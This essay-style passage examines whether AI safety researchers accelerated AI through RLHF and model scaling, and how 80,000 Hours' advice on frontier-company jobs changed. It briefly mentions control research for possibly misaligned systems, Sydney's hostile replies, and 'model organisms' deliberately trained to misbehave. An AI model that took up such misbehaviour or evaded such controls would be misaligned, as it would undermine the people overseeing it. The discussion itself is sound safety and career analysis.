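Alignment researchers had a reason to want stronger models, because a model that is too weak learns little from feedback. According to Ngo, Amodei drove the scaling from GPT-1 to GPT-2 and GPT-3 largely because he thought it would help alignment research. In 2019 Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao that OpenAI wanted a language model strong enough to discuss human values with. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher at OpenAI, told the author Sebastian Mallaby that the team had struggled to make models obey instructions, so it decided to make them stronger.

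Ngo takes both remarks from books based on interviews, so they are good evidence that people gave this reason. The evidence is weaker that Christiano opposed the scaling internally and that Amodei also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China. Ngo reports both as his own understanding, although Christiano has told him directly that he didn't support scaling up GPT-2.

Ngo has also had to retract a claim about Amodei's character, and his guesses about people's motives have held up less well than his account of who built what. He had contrasted people who kept dangerous ideas to themselves with Amodei, who he said would not hold back even a paper on scaling laws, which describe how models improve predictably with size. He retracted the claim after commenters replied that OpenAI had held the paper back for about six months and that, by one account, Amodei had opposed publishing it.

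Irving then made the case for language models at DeepMind. Its leaders had thought that an AI would need some kind of body, if only in a virtual world, and had paid little attention to GPT-2. In 2020 Irving and a colleague, Jack Rae, began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving later led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, which DeepMind presented as a way to improve alignment. Ngo considers Sparrow important for Gemini, the company's later flagship. He quotes Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who had expected RLHF to fail but came to think it was necessary for "a real chatbot".

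According to Ngo, DeepMind's researchers gave two safety reasons for this work. They argued that good safety research needed large models, and that language models were a safer path to AGI than the agents DeepMind was training by trial and error. Ngo recalls the second argument from conversations and can't say who first made it. He left the company in 2020, so he can't have seen much of this work himself.

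Ngo infers insincerity from the second argument, reasoning that people who were really afraid of reinforcement learning would hardly have pioneered RLHF. That inference seems too quick to me. An agent that learns everything by trial and error may pick up any strategy that earns reward, whereas RLHF starts with a model that has already learned from human writing and penalises it for straying from that starting point. Someone could consistently fear learning purely by trial and error much more than RLHF.

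### Anthropic's laboratory

In Anthropic's first paper, "A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment", researchers set out to train a model that was helpful, honest and harmless. Ngo points out that Anthropic had no such assistant to align. Its researchers created one so that they would have something to work on, and it became the predecessor of Claude. They defended this by saying that most earlier alignment research had been speculative or used very specialised systems, and that language models were now capable enough for researchers to tackle the problem directly.

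This is Ngo's best-documented case, because the published paper describes both the safety reason for the work and what was built. Ngo admits he doesn't know which of its authors sincerely believed they were helping alignment more than capabilities. The paper's definition of alignment also spread. Ouyang and colleagues used the same three words to define alignment for InstructGPT, although one of them, "helpful", covers most of what a customer pays for.

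The safety motive did sometimes hold Anthropic back. Ngo gives the company credit for not releasing Claude before ChatGPT came out.

### How much did RLHF speed things up?

A commenter on Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* quotes a UBS estimate that ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users two months after launch. If RLHF made that possible, alignment researchers helped set off the AI boom.

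Christiano (2023) defends his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He thinks it is hard to make progress on subtler alignment problems until someone has built the simple solution and seen where it fails, and that more ambitious methods of supervision need the same ingredients. He also thinks the work sped up AI only slightly, because imitating good answers works nearly as well, other people would have adopted RLHF before long, and safety researchers were a small part of the field. He guesses that his work from 2017 to 2020 brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

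Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, disagreed in the comments. He estimated that ChatGPT had brought roughly $10 billion of extra investment into AI, and he attributed most of that to RLHF. He also did not believe that others would soon have done the same, since the only other company he knew of with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. Ngo's account of Sparrow fits this argument, because Irving had also come from OpenAI.

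The evidence on RLHF itself is mixed. Human preferences clearly helped, but reinforcement learning was not the only way to use them. Christiano cites comparisons that found only a modest difference between two OpenAI models, one trained with supervised learning and the other with RLHF. But the supervised model had learned from answers that people rated highly, so it had used human feedback too. WebGPT's best version also used human feedback without reinforcement learning. It wrote 64 answers and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Labelers preferred this method to plain imitation 68% of the time, compared with only 58% for reinforcement learning.

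Habryka and Ngo both point to Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that became notorious for its hostile replies, as an example of what happens without RLHF. Ngo states as fact that Microsoft hadn't used the technique, while Habryka says he is relying on guesses by the writer Gwern.

Christiano and Habryka disagreed less about timelines than they had seemed to. Christiano guessed that AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, and Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which by his figures means RLHF brought AGI forward by at least four to eight weeks. He worried even more that Google and Microsoft were now racing each other, which would make regulation harder.

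In the same exchange, Christiano conceded that he had expected the more ambitious methods to start working on much smaller models and was wrong by a factor of about a hundred, so researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF. He also said that the big argument against the safety community's record was that its members had helped to train language models at all. That criticism applies more to GPT-3 and Gopher than to InstructGPT, and the possible effect is much larger. One of Ngo's commenters thinks Ngo exaggerates the harm, but allows that the community as a whole may have brought AI forward by as much as two to four years.

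### The overhang argument

Some researchers thought that a faster start could make AI safer by limiting an overhang, a stock of some resource, usually computing power, that builds up while AI systems make little use of it. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) describes the worry that if transformative AI arrives later, more computing power will be available and the last stages of development will go faster, leaving less time to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are still safe.

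If the last stage takes twelve months with this year's chips, and the stock of chips doubles every year, then researchers who reach that stage a year later will finish it in only six months. Starting the last stage a year sooner gives them a year less for general preparation but six more months in it, when safety research may be most useful. Christiano used this kind of reasoning to defend both RLHF and early investment in language models.

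Ngo starts from the simplest view of progress, that earlier work lets people do more later. The overhang argument overcomes this only if something that nobody is speeding up limits later progress. But safety-minded people found reasons to speed up algorithms, investment and public awareness of AI, each assuming that some other limit would hold. Ngo calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps", because the limit is always whatever no safety researcher has decided to work on yet.

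The last such limit was the supply of chips, and investment in AI has since grown enormously. In the example above, if an earlier start attracts enough money to double the stock of chips a year early, the last stage still takes six months, and the year of preparation is lost without any benefit. Ngo adds that many safety researchers now expect AI systems to improve themselves through better software alone. He thinks that if they are right, work that people justified by the hardware overhang has only brought that self-improvement closer.

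Ngo had a more personal reason for doubt. He remembers Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, arguing that faster progress in algorithms would reduce the overhang. Ngo later learned that Altman was planning to raise huge sums for new chip factories, which would increase the overhang.

A commenter replied that Ngo had misread the overhang argument. According to the commenter, its supporters always agreed that acceleration brings dangerous AI sooner, and claimed only that progress would be slower once AI had reached a given level. That could still be true of self-improving software, which would have fewer chips to run on. The commenter accepted that the argument is weaker if impressive models attract more investment in hardware. They plainly have, so the argument now looks like a poor defence of the early work, though it was reasonable to believe before anyone knew how large that investment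 would be.

### Rationalisation and silence

Ngo thinks these mistakes all came from the way the community judged research. People asked what difference their work would make, given what everyone else was likely to do. Nobody can observe what would have happened if they had turned a job down, and the future could go many ways, so someone who wants a job can usually imagine a future in which taking it helps.

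In the comments, he describes how the justifications became more indirect. Christiano's early theory addressed the alignment problem directly. RLHF was meant to make that kind of work possible, and larger models were meant to make RLHF possible. Each step sounds sensible, but the argument depends on three claims: larger models help RLHF, RLHF leads to better supervision, and better supervision solves alignment. If each has an independent 70% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is only about a third. Larger models make AI more powerful whether or not all three are true.

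"Someone else will do it anyway" was another argument of this kind. Ngo doesn't remember how the ChatGPT team justified the launch, but he expects they said something like this. The most likely competitors were at DeepMind and Anthropic, where other people worried about alignment could say the same about OpenAI.

The community might have caught these errors if its members had criticised one another more freely. Ngo blames the lack of criticism on a fear of publicly criticising powerful people and a custom of assuming that everyone means well. He could find no public criticism that Christiano made of OpenAI while working there, and thinks people took Christiano's good reputation as a reason to trust the company. Ngo also criticises himself for once voting down a forum post because he was afraid the alignment community would alienate OpenAI.

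Another commenter thinks sincere disagreement about an immature field explains most of what happened, without any need for self-deception. Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, instead describes a process of selection. In early 2023 his group discussed several ways to make language models more capable, including letting them work through a problem in writing. It published none of these ideas and went back to theory. Kulveit says people get little credit for holding back in this way. The group then had trouble keeping staff and raising money, although its funding has since recovered.

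His group shows that a narrow focus on alignment could keep researchers out of capabilities work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older alignment organisation, also kept its research private by default for fear of advancing AI capabilities. But people who held back were less visible than those who built something, so newcomers had fewer examples of restraint to follow.

### Did the safety gains outweigh the speed?

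Someone could accept nearly all of Ngo's history and still think the researchers did more good than harm. 80,000 Hours grants that RLHF is an alignment technique that arguably also sped up the whole field. It still guesses that a lot of alignment research reduces risk on balance, though it notes that people disagree sharply about which research does. It offers no calculation, so its guess is a different judgement from Ngo's but doesn't refute it.

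Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's team on supervising AI systems that are hard for people to check, gave the most detailed reply. He agrees that he would have made many of the same choices as Christiano, and that he should change course if those choices made things worse. But he doesn't think Ngo has shown that they did. He points out that today's models could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't, that they write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor, and that they can help with safety research whose answers are hard to check. Marks thinks that building AI from language models probably contributed a lot to all of this. He also argues that trying RLHF first made scientific sense, because nobody can tell whether a complicated method works without a simple one to compare it with.

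Ngo answered that many things had gone better than he expected, but mostly through luck. He declined to add up the benefits and harms, because that would require the same kind of guesses about what would have happened otherwise that he accuses the community of abusing. But his case needs a rough estimate of the harm. The researchers never denied that acceleration was bad, a point that another commenter, Lukas, pressed him to acknowledge. They thought other benefits could outweigh it, and Ngo can't show that they were wrong without knowing roughly how large the harm was.

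A commenter told Ngo that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist about alignment, had praised a follow-up paper on RLHF. Another explained that Yudkowsky liked its measurement of how the method breaks down under pressure. Ngo said this moved him a little towards thinking that RLHF had been a reasonable bet at the time.

### What a longer list of goals could add

Broad agendas can't be the main reason safety-minded people do capabilities work. Researchers could justify their work on InstructGPT, WebGPT, GPT-3, Gopher, Sparrow and Anthropic's assistant by appealing to misalignment, without mentioning digital minds or democracy. Even training the largest models, which is about as far from safety research as a job at these companies gets, needed no other justification.

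The comparison is limited because Ngo chose cases in which alignment researchers advanced capabilities and doesn't count the people who stayed out. The earlier agenda was also broader in practice than it sounds. Ngo notes that advancing alignment expanded to include preventing overhangs and buying time for later work, and that Anthropic's staff also talk about beating OpenAI or China. A commenter called Tom thinks that people first promised to advance alignment faster than capabilities, and that when they mostly advanced capabilities, they began to say it would be worth it to have people who care about extinction in positions of power. If Tom is right, broader goals can be a result of joining a company as well as a cause.

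A longer list of causes still makes it easier to rationalize a job. Suppose a job helps no cause, but for each cause there is a one in ten chance that some plausible story says it does. Someone with one cause will find a story 10% of the time. Someone with eight, the length of MacAskill's list if AI safety counts as one, will find at least one about 57% of the time (1 − 0.9^8), assuming the chances are independent. A longer list also makes it easier to keep defending a project after the first justification fails. An alignment researcher who learns that a project has mainly sped up AI has to defend it as alignment or give it up, while someone with the longer list can start to defend it as work on AI character.

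The extra reasons that broad agendas give for joining an AI company matter most to economists, lawyers and others who couldn't already justify the job by its value for alignment. But these people probably add far less to a model's abilities than the small teams that developed RLHF, so each of them would speed up AI less.

Having more goals also gives people more reasons to refuse a job, such as the fear of AI-enabled coups. Whether a longer list of goals leads people into companies or away from them depends on whether they consult it before or after they decide. Ngo proposes that people state in advance which beliefs a decision depends on, then say publicly if one of those beliefs turns out to be false or their reasons change. For instance, a researcher who joined a company to work on AI character could name the kinds of product work that would make them leave.

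## How has career advice about these companies changed?

If a longer list of causes makes company jobs easier to justify, career advisers should have recommended those jobs more readily as their own lists grew. 80,000 Hours is a good test case because it published its advice on frontier AI companies in 2023, rewrote it in 2024 and has changed its priorities since. Its record mostly goes against the critics, since the rewrite was stricter than the original and one of its podcast hosts took a stricter position still in 2026. The wider agenda has changed 80,000 Hours' list of problems far more than its advice about employers, although one footnote contains an exception that now covers more company jobs than it did when staff wrote it.

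### June 2023: well beyond safety jobs

When 80,000 Hours first reviewed jobs at leading AI companies in June 2023, its recommendation was already "it's complicated". It thought that such a job was the best option for some of its readers, but that some of these jobs might do great harm. Staff had asked 22 well-informed people whether someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe should be open to jobs that also advance AI capabilities. Eleven replied, with a range of views. When a reader asked how to choose between companies, staff replied that they had no confident view, only an impression that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic took existential risk more seriously than the others.

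The advice covered more than safety research. 80,000 Hours pointed readers to its reviews of information security, software engineering, data collection for alignment and non-technical jobs at AI companies. It expected people early in their careers to benefit mainly by building career capital, because beginners do little good or harm.

80,000 Hours took a similar view of capabilities work. It regarded advancing AI capabilities in general as "probably harmful", but thought that many capabilities jobs, especially junior ones, would do no harm and might help. It guessed that it was right to occasionally recommend jobs that could harmfully advance capabilities, but said it could easily change its mind. Unless people felt very good about the company, it advised them to avoid only work on making the training of very large models more efficient and, more tentatively, marketing, commercialisation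 and fundraising.

This was the more permissive of the two versions. 80,000 Hours wrote it for people who wanted to prevent an existential catastrophe, and did not base it on concerns about digital minds or space governance.

### August 2024: a shorter list

In May 2024, 80,000 Hours decided to revise the review because the past year's events had made it more worried about the companies. OpenAI's board had fired Sam Altman for alleged dishonesty, but he had returned after employees threatened to leave. Several senior safety staff had then resigned, reportedly because OpenAI hadn't given them the 20% of its computing power that it had publicly promised. According to the new version of the review, OpenAI had also used financial incentives to make departing staff promise not to criticise it.

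The verdict is still "it's complicated", but the jobs that 80,000 Hours now recommends are all meant to reduce the risk of catastrophe:

- technical safety research and engineering, including alignment, threat modelling and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model)
- some AI governance research and advocacy
- designing and running a company's procedures for releasing its systems safely
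- information security, for example protecting a model from theft

80,000 Hours says that "the vast majority of jobs" at frontier companies mainly make the company more successful and speed up progress towards transformative AI. These include research and engineering on more powerful models, as well as business, product, marketing, design, communications, fundraising, HR, sales and operations. It recommends "steering clear" of these jobs unless the applicant trusts the company's leadership and structures enough to "feel awesome" about them being a force for good.

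80,000 Hours therefore lists most capabilities-adjacent roles as jobs to avoid, and it has dropped its reassurance about junior capabilities work. A footnote discusses the argument for doing a slightly harmful job temporarily to do more good later. One anonymous adviser had defended this by noting that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more capabilities researcher would add only a six-thousandth to the total. 80,000 Hours is wary of such reasoning but doesn't rule it out, and it generally wants people to build career capital elsewhere. The history of RLHF is another reason to doubt the argument, because a few alignment researchers at OpenAI had far more effect than their share of the field would suggest.

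80,000 Hours also became less optimistic about changing a company from within. In 2023 it listed the chance to shape a company's approach to governance, security and standards among the main advantages of joining. In 2024 it wrote that influencing culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to take a job there, though it could be a bonus.

80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reducing roles try out for other roles instead. It doesn't say which companies did this or how often. If the practice is common, advice to apply only for alignment jobs could still lead some people into product engineering at these companies.

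The main text accepts a job that passes either the catastrophe test or the trust test. The trust test is the bigger loophole, because it can admit any job and the applicant decides whether it applies. 80,000 Hours warns that a company's staff "are selected for their belief in the company's decisions", so asking them is a poor way to find out whether a job passes. It also sends readers to AI Lab Watch, a website that scores companies on safety, where Anthropic had the highest overall score at the time, so readers could use the exception most easily for Anthropic.

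### A footnote on benefiting society

In a footnote, 80,000 Hours says that a job can help without directly targeting catastrophic risk. Its examples are an operations job that improves a safety team's coordination with the rest of the company, and work on new initiatives meant to raise the chance of "a beneficial outcome for society". It says it has written less about such jobs but would guess "they're often helpful".

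Work on AI character, model welfare or the economic effects of AI could qualify under that wording, even if the applicant doesn't trust the company. 80,000 Hours doesn't say how to tell a real initiative of this kind from an ordinary product team with a good mission statement. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, so a loose enough reading would include every job there.

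The footnote containing this exception was already there in August 2024, more than a year before MacAskill's proposal, so the broad agenda didn't produce it. The same two lines now cover far more jobs, because the companies have since created posts such as those in Anthropic's welfare programme and its institute. The footnote is the best evidence for the critics in 80,000 Hours' written advice, but it is only a guess, and few people choose a career because of a footnote.

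Another passage makes character work look safer than it may be. 80,000 Hours thinks that fine-tuning and other work after pretraining is generally less likely to accelerate AI than building bigger models, though it grants that this work improves products and so attracts investment. Much character work is fine-tuning. But a month after the rewrite, OpenAI released o1, the first of its reasoning models, which owed much of their ability to reinforcement learning after pretraining. The distinction was reasonable when 80,000 Hours drew it, but it is much weaker now.

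Staff have kept some details of the review up to date, such as the names of organisations, but its list of leading companies still dates from "summer 2024". 80,000 Hours last updated the review in August 2024, according to its own archive of material about Anthropic. A reader deciding in late 2026 whether to join a welfare team is therefore relying on advice from before most such teams existed.

### The dispute over the job board

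80,000 Hours also runs a job board, which sends people to employers more directly than a long review does. In the summer of 2024, after the resignations at OpenAI, members of the LessWrong forum argued that the board should stop listing the company's jobs.

The manager of the 80,000 Hours job board agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative and no longer trusted it to put existential safety first, but said that listing a job did not mean endorsing the employer. 80,000 Hours had already dropped OpenAI jobs with a looser connection to safety and listed only those in information security and direct safety work, a small part of what the company advertised. The argument for keeping the security jobs was that even a reckless company wants to stop competitors from stealing its models, and preventing that theft makes the world safer. Each listing from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic carried a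 link to the review.

When 80,000 Hours lost trust in a company, it kept only the jobs that pass the catastrophe test, as one would expect if its advice depended mainly on its opinion of the employer.

Critics answered that a job listing looks like an endorsement even if it isn't meant as one. One doubted that a new engineer at OpenAI could keep refusing work that served the product without losing the job. Another was about 55% confident that an OpenAI job with "safety" in its description had much to do with existential safety, and 25% confident that it did more good than harm to existential safety. If both figures are right, even a job that does concern existential safety has at most about a 45% chance of doing more good than harm (0.25 / 0.55). A defender replied that OpenAI's recent papers on interpretability and on supervising advanced AI were obviously attempts at safety research, and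 that the company had hardly ever moved such researchers to other work against their will. That reply addresses researchers' official assignments, but it doesn't rule out a slow drift towards safety work that also has commercial value, which was the critics' main fear.

Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, made a wider complaint that included the policy and support jobs the board listed at these companies. Ellen wouldn't have been surprised if half or more of the board's readers knew little about how the companies had behaved. Ellen thought these readers would see that 80,000 Hours had "handpicked" a job, read a short description that made the employer sound careful, and conclude that taking the job would improve safety. Limiting the OpenAI listings to security and direct safety work met this objection for that company. 80,000 Hours partly agrees with Ellen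 about policy jobs. It thinks governance staff at AI companies often do useful work, but sees a conflict of interest when a company helps write the rules for itself and its competitors.

A later critic, responding to 80,000 Hours' new YouTube channel, thought its advice had also done damage outside the companies. The critic argued that idealistic people who might have put up with low pay and insecurity in academia "had a green light" to join a company, so academia lost people who could have criticised the industry or advised governments independently. The critic suggested that 80,000 Hours flag the risky jobs or put them in a separate category, and stop showing company jobs at the top of its job board in the week of a big video. These changes would be easy to make and seem sensible even to someone who thinks many of the jobs are worth taking.

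### From many causes to many AI problems

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that it would put its proactive effort into helping people work on "safely navigating the transition to a world with AGI". It thought that frontier companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030 and that people had done fairly little to reduce the risks. It also said that many of its staff had already ranked AI as their top priority. It would keep its older material online, and one of its priorities for the year was connecting people with jobs in the field.

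This still narrowed the focus of 80,000 Hours as a whole, because the organisation would now put little new effort into other causes. A narrower focus can send more people to AI companies even if its advice about those companies stays the same. If one in ten of the people it steers towards AI eventually joins a frontier company, steering twice as many people towards AI will double the number who join, even if all of them care only about misalignment.

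The list of problems within AI has grown, though. In 2026, the 80,000 Hours website separates core problems from "emerging priorities". The core problems include loss of control, extreme power concentration, factory farming, global health and climate change. The emerging priorities are the moral status of digital minds, gradual disempowerment, the risk of suffering on a vast scale, AI-enhanced decision making, space governance and catastrophic AI misuse. The same list appears on 80,000 Hours' page *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk*, last modified in September 2026. Most of it overlaps with MacAskill's list.

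80,000 Hours has not changed its recommended careers to match. It lists nine AI-focused paths, including technical safety research, AI security, governance, advocacy, grantmaking and China-related work. None is specifically about AI character or welfare, and several are mostly outside the companies. Its archive has 26 items about power-seeking AI, 18 about digital minds and 8 about space governance, which gives some idea of what it has focused on. One item is an August 2025 interview with Kyle Fish about his experiments on AI welfare. An interview like that can make a company job attractive to a young philosopher even if nobody at 80,000 Hours recommends the job.

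The 80,000 Hours website files its Anthropic archive under the heading "Top-recommended organisations", which is less cautious than the review. This may be an old category that nobody has reconsidered, but it is hard to reconcile with advice to avoid most of the company's jobs.

### Advice from 2026

In May 2026, 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd published a rewritten edition of the organization's career guide, *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good*. Introducing an interview with Todd, Qureshi (2026) says the core message is that there is a surprisingly wide range of ways to help. Todd thinks AI companies could automate their own research within a few years.

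Todd still says that whether to work at frontier companies is a complicated question. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, a podcast episode from the same month, he said the companies are among the best places in the world for technical alignment and control research, partly because someone has to build the results into the product. (Control research looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned.) He added that outside groups such as Redwood Research had also done excellent work. He later discussed AI welfare and space governance as neglected fields, but didn't use either as a reason to join a company. Todd accepts the broad agenda but argues for company jobs on narrow grounds, which is some evidence that people can accept the agenda without treating it as a case for joining these companies.

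Todd was also suspicious of people's motives, pointing out how convenient it is to conclude that the most useful job is at a famous, fast-growing and well-paid company. He wanted anyone who joined to have a concrete plan and a reason why it had to be carried out inside the company. He suggested finding friends who will be blunt, and writing down in advance what one will do if the company crosses a certain line. Ngo proposed a similar remedy for alignment researchers' rationalisations.

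Todd thinks most people should join a company only if they share its mission, because those who disagree with it tend to leave within a couple of years. He would still like every leading company to have a few safety-minded people, if they can bear working there. This advice is good for employees, but if people follow it, the safety-minded staff at each company will mostly be those who already approve of the company, and they are the least likely to object when it does something wrong.

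Todd's view of timing also weakens the old argument for taking a job to learn. Someone who spends a year becoming 20% more productive needs about five years of work to make up for it (1 / 0.2 = 5). That year is a good investment in a forty-year career, but it only roughly breaks even if the next five years are the most important. Todd still tells people to plan over at least five to ten years and not to give up on career capital. However, the 2023 review used career capital to justify junior jobs that did little direct good, and those jobs are harder to defend on his timeline.

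Robert Wiblin went further in October 2026, when he asked the staff of AI companies to reconsider their jobs. According to a summary in 80,000 Hours' list of recent releases, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), his main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. He argued that staff who think this could begin as early as next year should make sure their own work delays it or makes it less dangerous. He thought that helping with capabilities "looks worse than before", that purely commercial work needed their help less and less, and that new opportunities outside the companies were worth considering.

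Wiblin isn't telling everyone to leave. In another episode that autumn, he asked for more staff to object openly inside their companies, and for more investigators and campaigners outside. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, a page of advice for company employees and others, likewise says that employees have rare influence that "may disappear soon". It gives three examples from OpenAI: current employees who questioned the company's political activities; Jade Leung, who left and is now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute; and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left and co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*.

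These changes all made the advice stricter while the agenda was getting wider. Breadth may still have had an effect, because the models also became more dangerous in the same period, and the advice might have become even stricter without the wider agenda. Published advice also doesn't show what advisers say in private calls or whom they recommend for jobs. 80,000 Hours hired about 20 people in the first half of 2026 and plans to do more headhunting, tailored to what hiring managers need. How many of those managers work at frontier companies may matter more than anything in the review.

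### Rogero and Karnofsky

Other advisers give simpler answers. The writer Joe Rogero tells people who worry about AI not to take jobs at frontier companies. He finds it hard even to construct a good case for joining one, because he thinks nobody who enters the field now will be able to slow the development of superhuman AI from inside. Someone replied that a group's decisions depend on what its members believe, and called joining a frontier company "an incredible opportunity". Another participant guessed that Rogero would put the developers' chance of aligning superhuman AI well below 20%.

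If that guess is right, the disagreement is the one Todd described. He thinks people disagree about company jobs mostly because they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Those who think alignment research has no real hope see an indefinite pause as the only way to avoid catastrophe, and a company job does nothing to bring about a pause. Those who expect humanity to avoid catastrophe, and want to improve the odds, are much keener on the jobs. Neither position depends on how many other AI problems a person cares about.

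Holden Karnofsky has been more open to company jobs. On his blog Cold Takes, he listed the jobs he thought most valuable at the time, and warned that the list would change a lot from year to year. Safety research and information security came first, then "other roles at AI companies", which he thought suited generalists but had "major pros and cons". Jobs in government, think tanks and politics followed. 80,000 Hours, by contrast, later told people to avoid most of the general company jobs. Karnofsky's reasons also had to do with catastrophe. In an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued that a careful company can develop cheap safety measures for others to copy and try out policies that regulators could later require.

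### What the advisers' ties can show

Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He also co-founded Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, which is 80,000 Hours' largest funder. The review links to an article by Karnofsky on what AI companies can do to reduce risk, with a footnote disclosing the marriage, the funding and Amodei's equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. 80,000 Hours has updated the footnote with the grantmaker's new name, but not to say that Karnofsky now works at Anthropic.

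Ties like these are a reason to check advice more carefully, but they can't show that it is wrong or that the adviser would have advised differently without them. Karnofsky may recommend company jobs because his family profits from them, or he may equally have joined Anthropic because he believed the advice he was already giving.

The actions of 80,000 Hours are more informative than its connections. It told readers to avoid most jobs at Anthropic, and in October 2026 Wiblin attacked the company for promoting a federal bill that he thought would make dangerous training harder to stop. Both would be unlikely if 80,000 Hours were simply serving its funder's friends. Coefficient Giving also seems willing to fund the companies' critics. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads its grantmaking on AI governance, told 80,000 Hours that the world urgently needs organisations to check the companies' safety claims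 and hold them accountable, and that many such projects could attract substantial funding.

Bias could still affect which questions 80,000 Hours thinks to ask. It based its review partly on surveys of people it considers experts, and an organisation close to the industry will probably know many experts who are also close to the industry. Those who commented on the 2024 draft included Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, but also Zach Stein-Perlman, who created AI Lab Watch to hold the companies to account. The review doesn't discuss whether safety-minded recruits lend a company legitimacy, although 80,000 Hours lists that danger in its newer advice on jobs in national security. Williams sees such closeness to the industry as a reason for humanists to take the lead instead of effective altruists.

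A fairer test would be whether 80,000 Hours treats similar conduct alike. It cut its OpenAI listings after OpenAI broke a promise to its safety team and pressured departing staff to keep quiet. If Anthropic did something comparable and 80,000 Hours kept all of Anthropic's listings, the ties would start to look like an explanation.

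## Where do people trained in AI safety end up?

80,000 Hours made its advice stricter, but nobody has to follow it. If the broad agenda sends safety-minded people into frontier AI companies, the effect should eventually show in where they work. Several people and programmes have tried to count them. One count suggests that Anthropic employs more than half of the talent in AI safety, and another suggests that barely 1% of a leading fellowship's alumni work on capabilities. Both could be true, because the first counts people by employer and the second by type of work.

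### Does Anthropic employ half the field?

In an online dispute about whether it is fair to treat EA and Anthropic's leaders as one group, Oliver Habryka wrote that more than half of the "talent-weighted safety people in EA" work for Anthropic. When another commenter asked why he thought so, he said that he had made spreadsheets over the years and run the number by other people, and that his current guess was about 55%.

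This claim covers only people connected with EA, which leaves out many academics and government staff. "Talent-weighted" presumably means that people Habryka considers very able count for more. He gave no names or weights, so readers can't check the figure from his comment. When he also tried listing the organisations that have full-time safety staff, Anthropic's share came out well above 50%, but he thought this method overcounted.

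Weights can change such a figure a great deal. Suppose EA has 1,000 people in AI safety and 200 of them work at Anthropic, an unweighted share of 20%. To get to 55%, Habryka would have to value each of those 200 people nearly five times as much as each of the other 800 (200 × 4.9 = 980, and 980 / 1,780 = 55%).

A headcount of the whole field would give Anthropic a much lower share. Ryan Kidd, the chief executive of MATS, thinks the field has 2,000 to 4,000 full-time staff. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson counted roughly 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves about 170 for Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Even if all 170 worked at Anthropic, they would make up less than 9% of Kidd's lower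 figure. However, Olson's count doesn't define safety work, and Habryka may have included EAs at Anthropic who do something else.

The commenter who questioned Habryka doubted the 55% figure, especially if it included non-technical people. Many of those people work elsewhere, in policy, grantmaking or operations. The commenter also thought that Anthropic's leaders hold very different views from most EAs in AI safety, so working for the same company wouldn't prove that they agree.

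When someone accused METR of using up a lot of the community's talent, Beth Barnes, who runs METR, replied that Anthropic had taken far more. She named 30 people there who had worked on technical safety for several years, expected to be wrong about two of them, and guessed that there were about 30 more she was less sure of. By her account, 21 of the 30 had worked on safety at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and nine had come from universities or nonprofits. Anthropic had therefore drawn most of them from its competitors, although an outside group that had hoped to hire people leaving OpenAI also lost potential recruits.

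In the same exchange, Barnes and a critic agreed on most of the biographies of METR employees but came up with very different numbers of safety people, because they disagreed about who counts as one. Barnes had said that only two or three employees had worked full-time on technical safety before joining. The critic then named more than a dozen with long ties to the field. Barnes answered that most of them had been students, grantmakers or part-timers, or had done policy work.

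### One person out of 72

The smaller figure comes from MATS, which mostly trains people for technical safety research. In early and mid-2024, MATS asked alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, what they were doing. Seventy-two of them (46%) answered. Of these, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment or control, and another 29% did alignment research independently. Only 1.4% chose "working/interning on AI capabilities".

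That 1.4% is one person. MATS originally published a figure of 7% and listed five people, then corrected it. Two of the five had not finished the programme in the right period, and two others first answered in September 2024, too late for the statistics. MATS still printed how the three who had finished in the right period described their work. One wrote "Pretraining team at Anthropic", another wrote "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", and the third was at the incubator Entrepreneur First, working on start-ups meant to improve AI safety. MATS calculated that adding the two late answers would raise the share to 4.1% (3 out of 74), but thought this would be misleading because several other alumni had also answered late and would still be missing.

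The two people in pretraining trained at MATS when its name stood for "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars", at least two years before MacAskill proposed a wider agenda. Two people are very little evidence, but their paths fit the history of RLHF, in which people who came to work on alignment ended up building models.

The survey also doesn't show how many alumni work at frontier companies. When a reader asked for that number, MATS replied that people on the companies' safety teams had mostly ticked "alignment/control", and that some had ticked capabilities as well. It promised to research each person's employer and publish the results separately. The 49% therefore includes an unknown number of company staff. One of them was about to join Evan Hubinger's team at Anthropic, which studies "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. This person cited the value of the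 research, experience at a frontier company, career capital and savings, none of which depends on caring about a long list of AI problems.

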